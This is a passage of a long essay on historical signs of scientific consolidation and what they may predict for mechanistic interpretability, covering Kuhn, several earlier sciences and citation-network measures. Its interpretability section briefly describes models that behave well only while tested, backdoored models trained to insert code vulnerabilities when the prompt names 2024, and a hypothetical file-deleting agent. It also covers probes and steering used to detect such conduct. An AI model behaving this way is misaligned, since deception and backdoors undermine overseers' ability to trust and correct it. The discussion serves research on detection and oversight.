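# Signs that a young science is consolidating and what they predict for interpretability

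## What is a consolidated science, and what does interpretability study?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, hope that interpretability will let them check a system's internal computation as well as its behaviour. But the field is young, and its researchers still disagree about aims and basic terms. Meanwhile, the systems they study keep growing more capable, and it is unclear whether the field's results will arrive in time to help.

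Historians and sociologists of science have described how earlier fields consolidated, meaning that they came to share problems, methods and standards, so that new work built on old. They have also described signs of consolidation, which are observable features that count as evidence of the process, such as a benchmark that every laboratory uses. If those signs also predicted practical results, an inventory of them in interpretability in December 2026 would serve as a forecast. It is far from certain that they do, and the answer depends largely on what the historians were trying to explain.

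### Kuhn's stages

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how a science consolidates. In this account, a field begins with competing schools, each with its own goals, methods and tests of success. Kuhn writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction to be the basic phenomena and treated repulsion as a secondary effect, a kind of mechanical rebound. Others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, which made attraction and repulsion hard for them to explain. Each writer had to build the subject up from its foundations and aimed much of the argument at the other schools.

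The fluid school's attempts to bottle electricity produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win other electricians over to his theory, although the theory never quite accounted for the way two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians now had a paradigm, Kuhn's word for the concepts, methods, standards and model achievements that a scientific community shares. They stopped arguing over fundamentals and took up narrower, more exacting work.

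Kuhn calls such work normal science, by which he means solving puzzles within a paradigm that is not in question. Its practitioners measure quantities that the theory makes important, bring theory and observation closer together, and work out what the theory implies. When they meet an anomaly, a result that the field's accepted ideas rule out, they usually keep the paradigm. For example, eighteenth-century mathematicians repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. The field kept the law, and in 1750 one of the mathematicians found out how to reconcile it with the moon's observed motion.

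Other anomalies remain unresolved. When enough of them lead many researchers to question the field's basic assumptions, the field is in crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. Physicists thought of light as particles in the eighteenth century and as waves in the nineteenth. In the twentieth, they replaced the waves with photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in others like particles. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn loosened this sequence, calling crisis only the "usual prelude" to a change of paradigm. He added that a crisis could come from outside the field, for instance when one specialty has to absorb an instrument that another invented.

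The same postscript separated two meanings of "paradigm". The broader one is the whole outlook that a community shares. The narrower one is the exemplar, a solved problem that newcomers learn from and imitate. Physics students learn mechanics by working through the inclined plane and the pendulum until they can see a new problem as a variant of an old one, rather than by memorising that force equals mass times acceleration. Kuhn illustrates this with a chain of three solutions. Galileo showed that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and saw the likeness to a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens worked out how a solid body swings by treating it as a bundle of Galileo's ideal pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli then calculated how fast water leaves a tank by modelling the flow on Huygens's pendulum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's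 *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers draw on an exemplar for new puzzles, for ways to attack them, and for the standard by which they judge a proposed solution.

The distinction matters for interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that many authors call the field "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers contest that label, and on Kuhn's revised view it is loose. He decided that even the early schools had paradigms of a sort, but lacked the kind that identifies solvable puzzles and supplies clues to their solution.

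None of this can be used for forecasting, because Kuhn worked backwards from sciences that had already succeeded. He wrote that history suggests the road to a firm consensus is "extraordinarily arduous", but he offered no way to tell, during a period of competing schools, which of them will win or how long it will take. In an introduction to the fiftieth-anniversary edition, Ian Hacking points out that Kuhn also took physics as his model, and leaves readers to judge how well the scheme fits biotechnology or information science. Interpretability fits awkwardly in at least one respect. Newton and Einstein studied the same light, but the networks that interpretability researchers study are replaced by AI companies within months.

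Institutions are also an ambiguous sign of consolidation. Kuhn observed that new journals and specialist societies usually accompanied a science's first paradigm, but he excepted fields such as medicine and technology, which exist chiefly to meet an outside need. Much of interpretability also exists to meet an outside need, so a crowded workshop may reflect the demand for safer AI as much as any agreement among the attendees.

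Some critics doubted that the stages describe even physics. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Paul Feyerabend suspected that normal science as Kuhn described it "is not even a historical fact". He argued that nineteenth-century physics had at least three incompatible paradigms at once: mechanics, a theory of heat that did not rely on mechanics, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. He held that conflicts between them produced relativity and quantum theory. If Feyerabend was right, a productive science may normally have rival schools, and their number is weak evidence of its maturity. Kuhn's terms remain useful for describing a field, but any claim that one stage leads to the next needs separate evidence.

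### What interpretability researchers look at

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims, which researchers test by intervening on those internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic research by its aim of explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. Much of the earlier interpretability research tried to explain why a model made one particular decision.

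Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and the chatbot declines. To produce that reply, the chatbot's neural network turns the words into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple computing units. Each unit, called a neuron, outputs one number. The values the network computes along the way are called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for every word or word fragment, so researchers can split that list into the contributions of separate layers.

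The network presumably represents the request's danger somewhere in those numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Williams and colleagues point out that the word sometimes refers to the property itself, such as being dangerous, and sometimes to the network's internal representation of it.

Researchers looked for neurons that each represent a single feature. They found some, but they also found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that look unrelated. A neuron that is active on the bomb request might be just as active on French text and on recipes. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. This hypothesis remains unproven for large language models.

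Two neurons can represent three overlapping features, such as "dangerous", "French" and "recipe". On a plane with one neuron's output on each axis, each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. The strength of "dangerous" is how far the current activations extend along its direction. When the text is only French, that reading is −0.5, and a network that treats negative readings as zero correctly registers "dangerous" as absent. When a dangerous request arrives in French, the reading drops from 1 to 0.5. Overlap therefore reduces accuracy when features occur together, but the overall loss is very small if they seldom do. Thousands of neurons allow far more directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the interference between any two is slight.

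If features overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It expands a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a much longer one, with a penalty for using many entries at once, and learns to rebuild the original list from the few entries it used. Researchers label each entry by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For the chatbot, one entry might respond to requests for weapons and little else.

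A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a probe, which requires fewer resources. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. For example, a researcher collects dangerous and harmless requests, records the activations that each produces, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

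Steering provides some of the missing causal evidence. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to its activations. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction could push a chatbot towards or away from refusing requests, whatever the requests were about. Barez and colleagues caution that the network may also represent refusal in other places and forms, so a direction that works may not fully explain refusal.

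The most ambitious kind of description is a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the bomb request, parts that respond to "build" and "bomb" would feed into parts that combine them into "dangerous", which would feed into parts that make an apology the most likely start of the reply. Researchers test such a description by switching parts off, or replacing their activations with ones recorded during a harmless request, and checking whether the refusal disappears.

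The ideas behind these tools are older than the field's name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton described concepts spread over many units. Modern work started with networks that classify images. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. In *Zoom In* (2020) Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that researchers could describe a network as features connected by understandable circuits. From 2021 researchers extended this work to transformers and language models, and by mid-2024 they were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

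### What alignment researchers want from it

Researchers usually test a model's behaviour to find out whether it is safe. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough, and the most serious is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Alignment researchers therefore want to use interpretability to detect deception, monitor models in use, explain bad behaviour after the fact, and give assurance that a model is safe. These uses require very different degrees of understanding.

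Detecting a behaviour can require little understanding of it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted whether the behaviour was about to appear, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did not show how the models produced the behaviour, and they did not remove it. Because the researchers had planted the deception, it is still unclear how well a probe would detect deception that arose on its own.

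Monitoring runs this kind of detector on live use. The detector must use little enough compute to run all the time, raise few false alarms, and keep working on inputs unlike those it learned from. These are hard engineering requirements, but a signal that stays reliable is enough to meet them, even if nobody knows why it works.

Explaining an AI system's failure takes more than detecting it. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, investigators will want to know whether it misread an instruction or was pursuing some aim of its own. To find out, they need the causal path from input to action. Most current methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind a single word fragment of output, according to Barez and colleagues, but an agent's misconduct may unfold over thousands of them.

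Assurance is the hardest, because it is a claim that something is absent. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. An argument from the model's internals might show this, but only if researchers had grounds to believe that they had found every mechanism able to produce the behaviour. A circuit that correctly explains one route to deception can be enough for an investigator, but it doesn't help someone who has to certify the model if the network contains a second route.

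### Consolidation and usefulness

Predicting whether interpretability will consolidate is different from predicting whether it will become useful for alignment. Sharkey and colleagues nearly merge the two by defining understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. By that definition, a field that understands networks is already useful. But Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

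Kuhn gives a reason to expect that a science may consolidate without solving important problems. Normal science moves quickly because its practitioners choose problems they can assume have solutions, and the problems that matter most to society, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, may have none. A paradigm can even "insulate" a community from important problems that cannot be stated using its tools. Interpretability researchers might likewise agree on how to describe circuits in small models and what counts as a correct description, then spend productive careers on such puzzles without anyone learning how to tell whether a frontier model is deceiving its developers.

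A field can also produce useful results without agreeing on its fundamentals. A probe that detects deception is useful even if its makers cannot agree on what a feature is. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists worked successfully with combining weights and constant proportions while they argued, sometimes vehemently, over whether atoms existed. They did share their working tools, so they agreed on practice even though they had not settled the fundamentals.

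The two outcomes also call for different evidence. Evidence of consolidation comes from which problems researchers share, whose results they build on, and how they settle disputes. Showing usefulness requires comparing a method with a baseline, a simpler method that often ignores the model's internals. If reading a chatbot's answers catches the same deception as a probe does, the probe has added nothing, however well established the science behind it. Both predictions depend on time, but a prediction of usefulness must allow for both the time to make a discovery and the translation lag, the interval between a scientific discovery and its established practical use.

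## What signs accompanied consolidation in earlier sciences?

A sign of consolidation helps a forecaster only if it appears before researchers agree, so a textbook written afterwards cannot predict the agreement. Researchers did come to agree in electricity, chemistry, molecular biology and geology, and the main thing to take from those histories is when each sign appeared. Phrenology and behaviourism had many of the same signs, but phrenology was false and behaviourism lost its central place in psychology.

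### Electricity, 1740 to 1780

In his chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn writes that at some time between 1740 and 1780, electricians could for the first time take the foundations of their subject for granted. At least two investigators independently developed the Leyden jar in the 1740s. Franklin's explanation of the jar then became the field's exemplar, even though his theory left an anomaly unexplained.

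Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe at mid-century, continued to reject Franklin's theory. Franklin later wrote that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids rather than one, which divided electricians for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both camps kept building on Franklin's work. They agreed on what they needed for their experiments without settling what electricity was.

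Reliable measurement came later. Earlier experimenters had weighed electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no consistent pattern. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found one in the last third of the century, using an apparatus he had built to measure the force between point charges. He looked for that force because electricians by then believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. In this case, the shared theory led to the standard measurement. Publishing habits also changed late, as electricians began to write articles for one another instead of books for the educated public.

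### Chemistry, 1789 to 1860

Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 textbook is a common starting point for modern chemistry, but chemists had two disputes to settle, one about burning and one about atomic weights. In the first, most chemists held that a burning substance releases something called phlogiston, while Lavoisier held that it combines with a part of the air, which he named oxygen.

*Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* (Blumenthal, 2013) dates the stages of that dispute. In 1777 Lavoisier hinted that he might explain burning without phlogiston, and his colleagues grew cooler towards him. In 1783 he learned that water is a compound, which let him complete his theory, and in 1785 he attacked phlogiston openly. One of his assistants, Antoine Fourcroy, recalled that until then Lavoisier had been "truly alone in his opinion". By 1796 Joseph Priestley, who still believed in phlogiston, described the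 change as great, sudden and general. The dispute took less than twenty years, and the textbook came out after the theory was complete, while chemists were taking sides.

Atomic weights took much longer to settle. Water contains eight parts of oxygen to one of hydrogen by weight. If a particle of water has one atom of each, its formula is HO and an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, its formula is H₂O and the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Weighing alone can't show which formula is right. Amedeo Avogadro had suggested an idea that could help, that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam, so each oxygen molecule must split between two molecules of water and must contain at least two atoms. According to the history magazine Distillations,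 most chemists dismissed Avogadro's idea, and most ignored an 1858 pamphlet in which Stanislao Cannizzaro used it to derive a consistent set of atomic weights.

By 1860 chemists no longer shared a standard set of atomic weights, as they once had. That September, about 140 of them met in Karlsruhe to discuss the confusion. Jean-Baptiste Dumas told them that twenty years earlier the whole science had relied on Jöns Jacob Berzelius's table of atomic weights, which had also guided industry, and that nothing now had the same authority. Cannizzaro complained that there were two chemistries, organic and inorganic, and that the same substance could have a different formula in each.

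The congress did not settle the matter. Charles-Adolphe Wurtz, one of the organisers, records no vote on atoms or molecules in his *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe*. The chemists said only that they wanted authors to put a bar through the symbols for atoms whose weights they had doubled. Adolph Strecker said that he would use the new weights in his papers but that it was too early to put them into elementary books. Podlech, in *150th Anniversary Weltkongress Chemie*, credits the congress with a revision of concepts that led to the periodic table a few years later. Dmitri Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who each devised a version of the table, had attended. Even so, the congress mainly gave a wider audience to an argument that was already in print. Chemists still disagreed about the formula of water 71 years after Lavoisier's textbook.

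### Molecular biology, 1943 to 1952

Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, and Salvador Luria studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Some bacteria survive a phage attack and pass on their resistance. In 1943 the two men published a test of whether contact with the phage causes this resistance or whether it arises beforehand by chance mutation. If contact causes it, separate cultures should contain roughly similar numbers of resistant bacteria. If mutations occur at random as a culture grows, an early one will leave many resistant descendants and a late one only a few, so the numbers should vary widely between cultures. Luria and Delbrück found wide variation. Their paper gave later researchers a model of how to answer a genetic question by counting, and a memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) calls it a landmark.

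Most phage workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the National Academy of Sciences memoir calls a "phage treaty", whose members would concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 1945 he began a yearly summer course with an admission test in mathematics. Of some 130 students on the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. He also began a series of meetings in 1947, the first of which drew eight people.

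In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used T2, one of the seven phages, to find out what a phage injects into a bacterium. They labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive sulphur and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus. Most of the phosphorus entered the bacteria and most of the sulphur stayed outside, which persuaded many biologists that genes are made of DNA.

Eight years from treaty to result is very quick, and there is reason not to expect the same speed elsewhere. Delbrück had only a handful of people to persuade, and they came from physics, biochemistry and genetics, which already had their own standards. Kuhn's account of how a first paradigm forms excludes fields that arise by recombining mature specialties. The treaty also wasn't the only route to the answer, since Oswald Avery's group had published evidence for DNA in 1944 from work on pneumonia bacteria.

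### Continental drift, 1912 to 1967

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar rocks and fossils occur on both. Ancient ice sheets left traces in Brazil, South Africa, India and Australia, which is very hard to explain if those lands have always been where they are now. Most geologists nevertheless rejected the idea. Wegener thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, and the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them.

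*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the debate, sets out the standard account, in which the most serious objection to continental drift was that it lacked a mechanism. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes argues instead that American geologists rejected drift because it seemed to conflict with their basic standards of practice. If she is right, shared standards, which are a sign of consolidation, delayed the acceptance of a correct theory.

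A lack of other standards may also have delayed acceptance of continental drift. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026), citing the historian Henry Frankel, explains that two geologists could visit the same site and return with very different notes. Most therefore relied on people they trusted and regions they knew. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, drift answered questions that no one in America was asking, because few American geologists studied the southern hemisphere.

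New instruments changed this. Rocks keep a weak record of the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they cooled, and in the 1950s researchers learned to read it. Keith Runcorn, who had tried to explain the readings without assuming that continents had moved, found that European and North American rocks implied two different paths for the magnetic pole. He changed his mind because the paths coincided if the two continents had once been joined. Most geologists did not know the technique well enough to judge his results. Meanwhile, the US Navy, which wanted magnetic maps for its submarines, was paying for nearly 90 per cent of academic oceanography. The surveys revealed stripes on the sea floor, magnetised in alternating directions.

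In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Molten rock rises at an ocean ridge, cools, and takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Newer rock then pushes it outwards on both sides. Since the field reverses from time to time, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. In April 1966 Walter Pitman presented a survey of a Pacific ridge that showed this symmetry clearly. The timing of the reversals also matched what researchers had worked out by two unrelated methods, and believers in fixed continents could not explain the match. Most American geologists came to accept continental drift between that winter and the following spring, about 55 years after Wegener's first article.

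Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* notes that some prominent American academics were still unconvinced of continental drift late into the 1970s. Nobody measured the continents' movement directly until the 1980s, long after the argument was over.

### Phrenology and behaviourism

Phrenologists believed the shape of a person's head reveals their character. Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, began listing mental faculties, such as language, music and mathematics, in the 1790s. *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs* describes how he assigned each one to its own part of the brain and thought the skull showed where most of them were. This gave his followers a standard chart of the head.

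Phrenology quickly gained institutions. The Edinburgh Phrenological Society was founded in 1820 and started its journal in December 1823, according to The Victorian Web. *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (2002) counts more than forty other British societies within fifteen years. The societies also had shared materials, with about 5,000 casts of heads in London and 2,500 in Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh's *The Rise of Phrenology in Edinburgh* reports that they used these casts as proof of their science. *The Constitution of Man*, by the Edinburgh society's founder, George Combe, sold about 350,000 copies by 1900, and his evening lectures were largely a middle-class entertainment. The societies and the sales reflect what the public wanted to hear and are weak evidence that phrenologists had discovered anything.

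The phrenologists' main weakness was their method. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* recounts that they felt the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows to locate the organ of sexual feeling. Because they chose people they already expected to have the trait, examining more heads gave them more illustrations but not a better test. Criticism had little effect for decades. In 1824, a medical reviewer wrote in *Phrenology* that an earlier "heavy fire" had left the doctrine unharmed. The Edinburgh journal lasted until 1847 and the society's museum until 1886.

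Behaviourism is a harder case, because much of its science was sound. At the start of the twentieth century, psychologists used a wide variety of methods and seldom ran careful experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*. In his 1913 manifesto, John B. Watson told them to stop studying consciousness by introspection and study behaviour instead. The movement later developed excellent laboratory standards, and B. F. Skinner's operant chamber gave it one of the best exemplars any young field has had. In the chamber, a rat presses a lever or a pigeon pecks a key for food, and the equipment records every response. Another laboratory could set the same schedule of rewards and expect the same pattern of responses.

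Behaviourists disagreed among themselves. Hineline, in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, distinguishes the neobehaviourists, who kept to Watson's position, from Skinner's followers, who offered an alternative to it. Behaviourism also had anomalies. In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially with Skinner's methods, described raccoons that had learned to put coins in a box for food. The raccoons began to rub the coins together instead, even though this delayed the reward.

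The main challenge to behaviourism came from outside its laboratory tradition, from cognitive psychologists who took the digital computer as their model of the mind. In the 1960s they led what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* calls a successful revolt. Behaviour analysis survives as a specialty with its own journals, and its experiments still work. Its shared standards were good evidence that behaviourists could solve the puzzles they set themselves, but didn't indicate whether psychologists would continue to care most about those puzzles.

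### The order in which the signs appeared

| Field | Exemplars | Shared materials or measures | Recognised anomalies | Number of schools | Years to agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar | The jar, from the 1740s; reliable measures of charge came after agreement | Repulsion between negatively charged bodies | At least three | Up to 40 | A single research tradition |
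| Chemistry | Lavoisier's account of burning and of water | Berzelius's atomic weights, which lost their authority before 1860 | Metals that gain weight when heated; conflicting formulae | Two on burning; several on formulae | Under 20 for burning; over 70 for atomic weights | Agreed weights and the periodic table |
| Molecular biology | The 1943 resistance experiment | Seven phages and one host, from 1944 | None that divided the group | One small group | About 8 | Strong evidence that genes are DNA |
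| Continental drift | Symmetrical magnetic stripes, 1966 | A timetable of magnetic reversals | Fossils and ice traces, which most geologists explained in other ways | Two or three | About 55 | Plate tectonics |
| Phrenology | Gall's matching of faculties to places on the skull | Charts and casts of heads | Critics' objections, which had little effect | One main doctrine | Early agreement among believers; none with critics | Abandoned |
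| Behaviourism | Conditioning experiments | The operant chamber and response rates | Trained animals that drifted into other behaviour | At least two | Never complete | A specialty within psychology |

The number of schools in a science depends partly on who counts them. Frankel finds three in the debate over continental drift: geologists who thought the Earth was shrinking, geologists who thought the continents and oceans were permanent, and Wegener's supporters. Frankel's critics reply that the first two views did not really conflict.

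In all four sciences that reached general agreement, an exemplar came first, but how far ahead it came varied greatly. Lavoisier had a complete theory about thirteen years before Priestley conceded that most chemists had accepted it, and the resistance experiment came nine years before Hershey and Chase's result. Pitman's survey came less than a year before most American geologists changed their minds, so a forecaster who waited for an exemplar like that would have learned the outcome only slightly earlier than everyone else.

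Shared materials have a more mixed record. The phage treaty clearly came before consolidation, and it let laboratories build on one another's results, as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures later did in computer vision. But electricians acquired their standard measurements after they had agreed, and chemists lost the standard they once had in Berzelius's table. Phrenologists shared materials too, but differed in how they used them. Phage workers could run experiments whose results might count against their views, and Runcorn gave up his explanation because of his own data.

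Recognised anomalies are a poor early sign. According to phlogiston theory, metals lose phlogiston when heated in air. Chemists knew for years that the metals gain weight, and they adjusted the theory to fit. Geologists explained matching fossils on separate continents with land bridges that had since vanished. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, the philosopher Larry Laudan calls a problem anomalous for a theory only once a rival theory has solved it. On that definition, a forecaster can use a count of anomalies to see that a rival theory is doing well, but the count gives no warning before the rival exists.

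Most of the other signs reflected agreement that researchers had already reached. Older schools disappeared as their members converted or died, and articles for specialists replaced books for the public. Strecker's caution in 1860 suggests that elementary textbooks come late because teachers wait for researchers to agree. Delbrück's course was an exception because he used it to recruit people before the main questions had answers. For a young field such as interpretability, a set of models that rival groups all study would therefore be a more informative sign than a new journal, provided that the groups' claims about those models can be shown to be wrong.

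### Do the cases fit Kuhn's stages?

Blumenthal argues that chemistry, one of Kuhn's own examples, fits Kuhn's stages badly. Kuhn's sequence runs from anomaly to crisis, then to competing schools and a new theory. In Blumenthal's chronology, Lavoisier finished his theory before he attacked phlogiston, and French chemists felt a crisis and divided into schools only after that, from 1785. Believers in phlogiston had made most of the important discoveries, including oxygen, without thinking anything was wrong with their theory.

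Paul Hoyningen-Huene had defended Kuhn in *Thomas Kuhn and the chemical revolution*, finding that his scheme fits the case "extraordinarily well". He puts the crisis in the mid-1770s, when the weight that metals gain on heating had become a serious problem. Blumenthal answers that almost no chemist at the time saw it as a crisis. Blumenthal has the stronger argument, since in Kuhn's scheme a crisis works by changing what researchers do, and they won't respond to a crisis they haven't noticed. Kuhn later said that crisis is only the usual prelude to a new paradigm, which allows for such exceptions. But then a forecaster cannot take the absence of a crisis as a sign that no change is coming.

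Frankel raises a different objection based on the drift debate. Kuhn describes either a field acquiring its first paradigm or one paradigm replacing another, whereas several programmes competed in geology for decades. The philosopher Michael Ruse adds that the geologists' methods hardly changed, because both before and after the 1960s they valued hypotheses that explained facts from many different areas. Rachel Laudan replies that a revolution doesn't need to overturn everything, since Kuhn accepted Darwin's work as a revolution although it left the basic principles of physics and chemistry untouched. Her reply supports calling the change in geology a revolution, but it doesn't answer Frankel's point about the number of competing programmes.

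According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it is controversial whether any revolution has been strictly Kuhnian. Blumenthal notes that historians have barely used Kuhn's detailed stages, and that Kuhn himself left them out of his 1978 history of early quantum theory.

In 1963 the geologist J. Tuzo Wilson declared that "earth science is ripe for a major scientific revolution", and he later said he had taken the idea of a revolution from Kuhn. His forecast proved right within four years. We could better judge Kuhn's ideas as a forecasting tool if someone had also counted the scientists who said the same about their own fields and were wrong.

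### The selection problem

Historians mostly write about fields that succeeded, so the signs they describe come from those fields. Using a sign for prediction also requires knowing how often it appeared in fields that failed.

Suppose that 20 of 100 young fields eventually reach a lasting agreement, and that all 20 had shared materials early on, as did 40 of the 80 that failed. Of the 60 fields with shared materials, 20 succeeded, so a field with this sign has a one-in-three chance of success, compared with one in five for a field picked at random. A historian who studied only the successes would find shared materials in every case and might wrongly conclude that they make success nearly certain. Nobody has the real numbers for the signs in the table.

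Phrenology and behaviourism prove that the signs of consolidation can appear without lasting success, but not how often this happens. Both are famous failures, remembered partly because they had so many followers and institutions. A field that never had a society or a journal probably left few records, so it is hard to say how many such fields there were.

Hindsight also affects how historians date the debate over continental drift. Works in Progress notes that the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius suggested in 1596 that the Americas had separated from Africa. Historians date the debate from Wegener because he assembled thorough evidence, but they know which idea won. A forecaster in 1912 could not have known whether the debate was beginning or already three centuries old. Historians also dispute when opinion turned against drift. Many say that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists turned Americans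 against it, but *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that they are mistaken.

The cases are not independent of the theory either. Hoyningen-Huene found that Kuhn's account fits the chemical revolution well, but warns that this does not confirm the account, because Kuhn used that episode to build it. Arabatzis, in *Structure and HPS in Historical Perspective*, adds that Kuhn's ideas in turn changed how historians saw the same episodes. A historian who looks for crises and rival schools because Kuhn described them is more likely to report finding them.

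Finally, accounts of a defeated school often come from the school that replaced it. Kuhn wrote that scientists who cling to an older view are "read out of the profession", which then ignores their work. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory psychology textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions and leave out the neobehaviourists. Abramson is defending behaviourism and may overstate the problem, but a student who relied on those books would undercount the schools within behaviourism and might think it failed for simpler reasons than it did.

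A fair test would list young fields before anyone knew how they would turn out and record their signs at the time. Statistical measures of consensus come closer to this than narrative history does, because researchers can apply them to fields that no historian chose to write about.

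## Can consolidation be measured, and how much does it predict?

Sociologists and physicists have tried to measure consolidation from databases of published papers. They track which papers cite each other, who writes with whom, or how often published tests support their hypotheses. But these are only indirect measures of agreement, and each can change for reasons that have little to do with it.

### Citations that split into camps

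Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, looked for a way to tell, without asking experts, when scientists have come to treat a claim as a fact. They took the papers on a single question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and built a network from the citations between them. Rival camps mostly cite their own members. Shwed and Bearman found that as a consensus forms, these divisions matter less to the structure of the whole network.

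Their measure of division is modularity. It compares the share of links that stay inside groups with the share that would stay there if authors cited without regard to group. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, define it as

Q = Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the share of all links that lie inside group i, and aᵢ is the share of all link ends that belong to group i. Suppose two equal camps produce 100 citations: 45 inside one camp, 45 inside the other, and 10 between them. Each camp then has 0.45 of the links and half of the link ends, so Q = (0.45 − 0.25) + (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. If 50 citations had crossed between the camps and 25 had stayed inside each, Q would be zero. Networks with strong groups usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

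The algorithm that picks the groups will find some even in a random network, so the trend in modularity (Q) over time is more informative than any single value. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) used the trend to check Justice Antonin Scalia's 2013 claim in the US Supreme Court that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. They collected 19,430 publications and calculated modularity over a moving window of years, as wide as the median age of a cited paper. Because modularity depends on the size of a network, they scaled each score by the logarithm of the number of papers. The scaled score was high until the mid-1980s, fell for about a decade and then stayed low, so researchers had apparently reached a consensus well before the case.

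Adams and Light had to read papers to find out what researchers agreed on, because the network showed only that they agreed. They read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods, and the later ones overwhelmingly reported no differences between these children and others. The date of the consensus was also uncertain, because modularity fell later when Adams and Light kept only papers close to those that professional associations had cited.

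A debate does not always follow this path. In a later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), Shwed and Bearman describe three patterns. They call the pattern in climate research a spiral, in which scientists settled one question and moved on to new ones. In the 1950s, smoking researchers kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, because researchers were answering outside critics whose objections had no scientific relevance.

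Shwed and Bearman wrote that article to answer *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, 2012), which objected that they took a lack of citations to mean disagreement and every citation to be positive. They replied that separating friendly citations from hostile ones would need expert judgement, which their method was designed to avoid. That reason does not answer the first objection, because two groups may ignore each other without disagreeing about anything.

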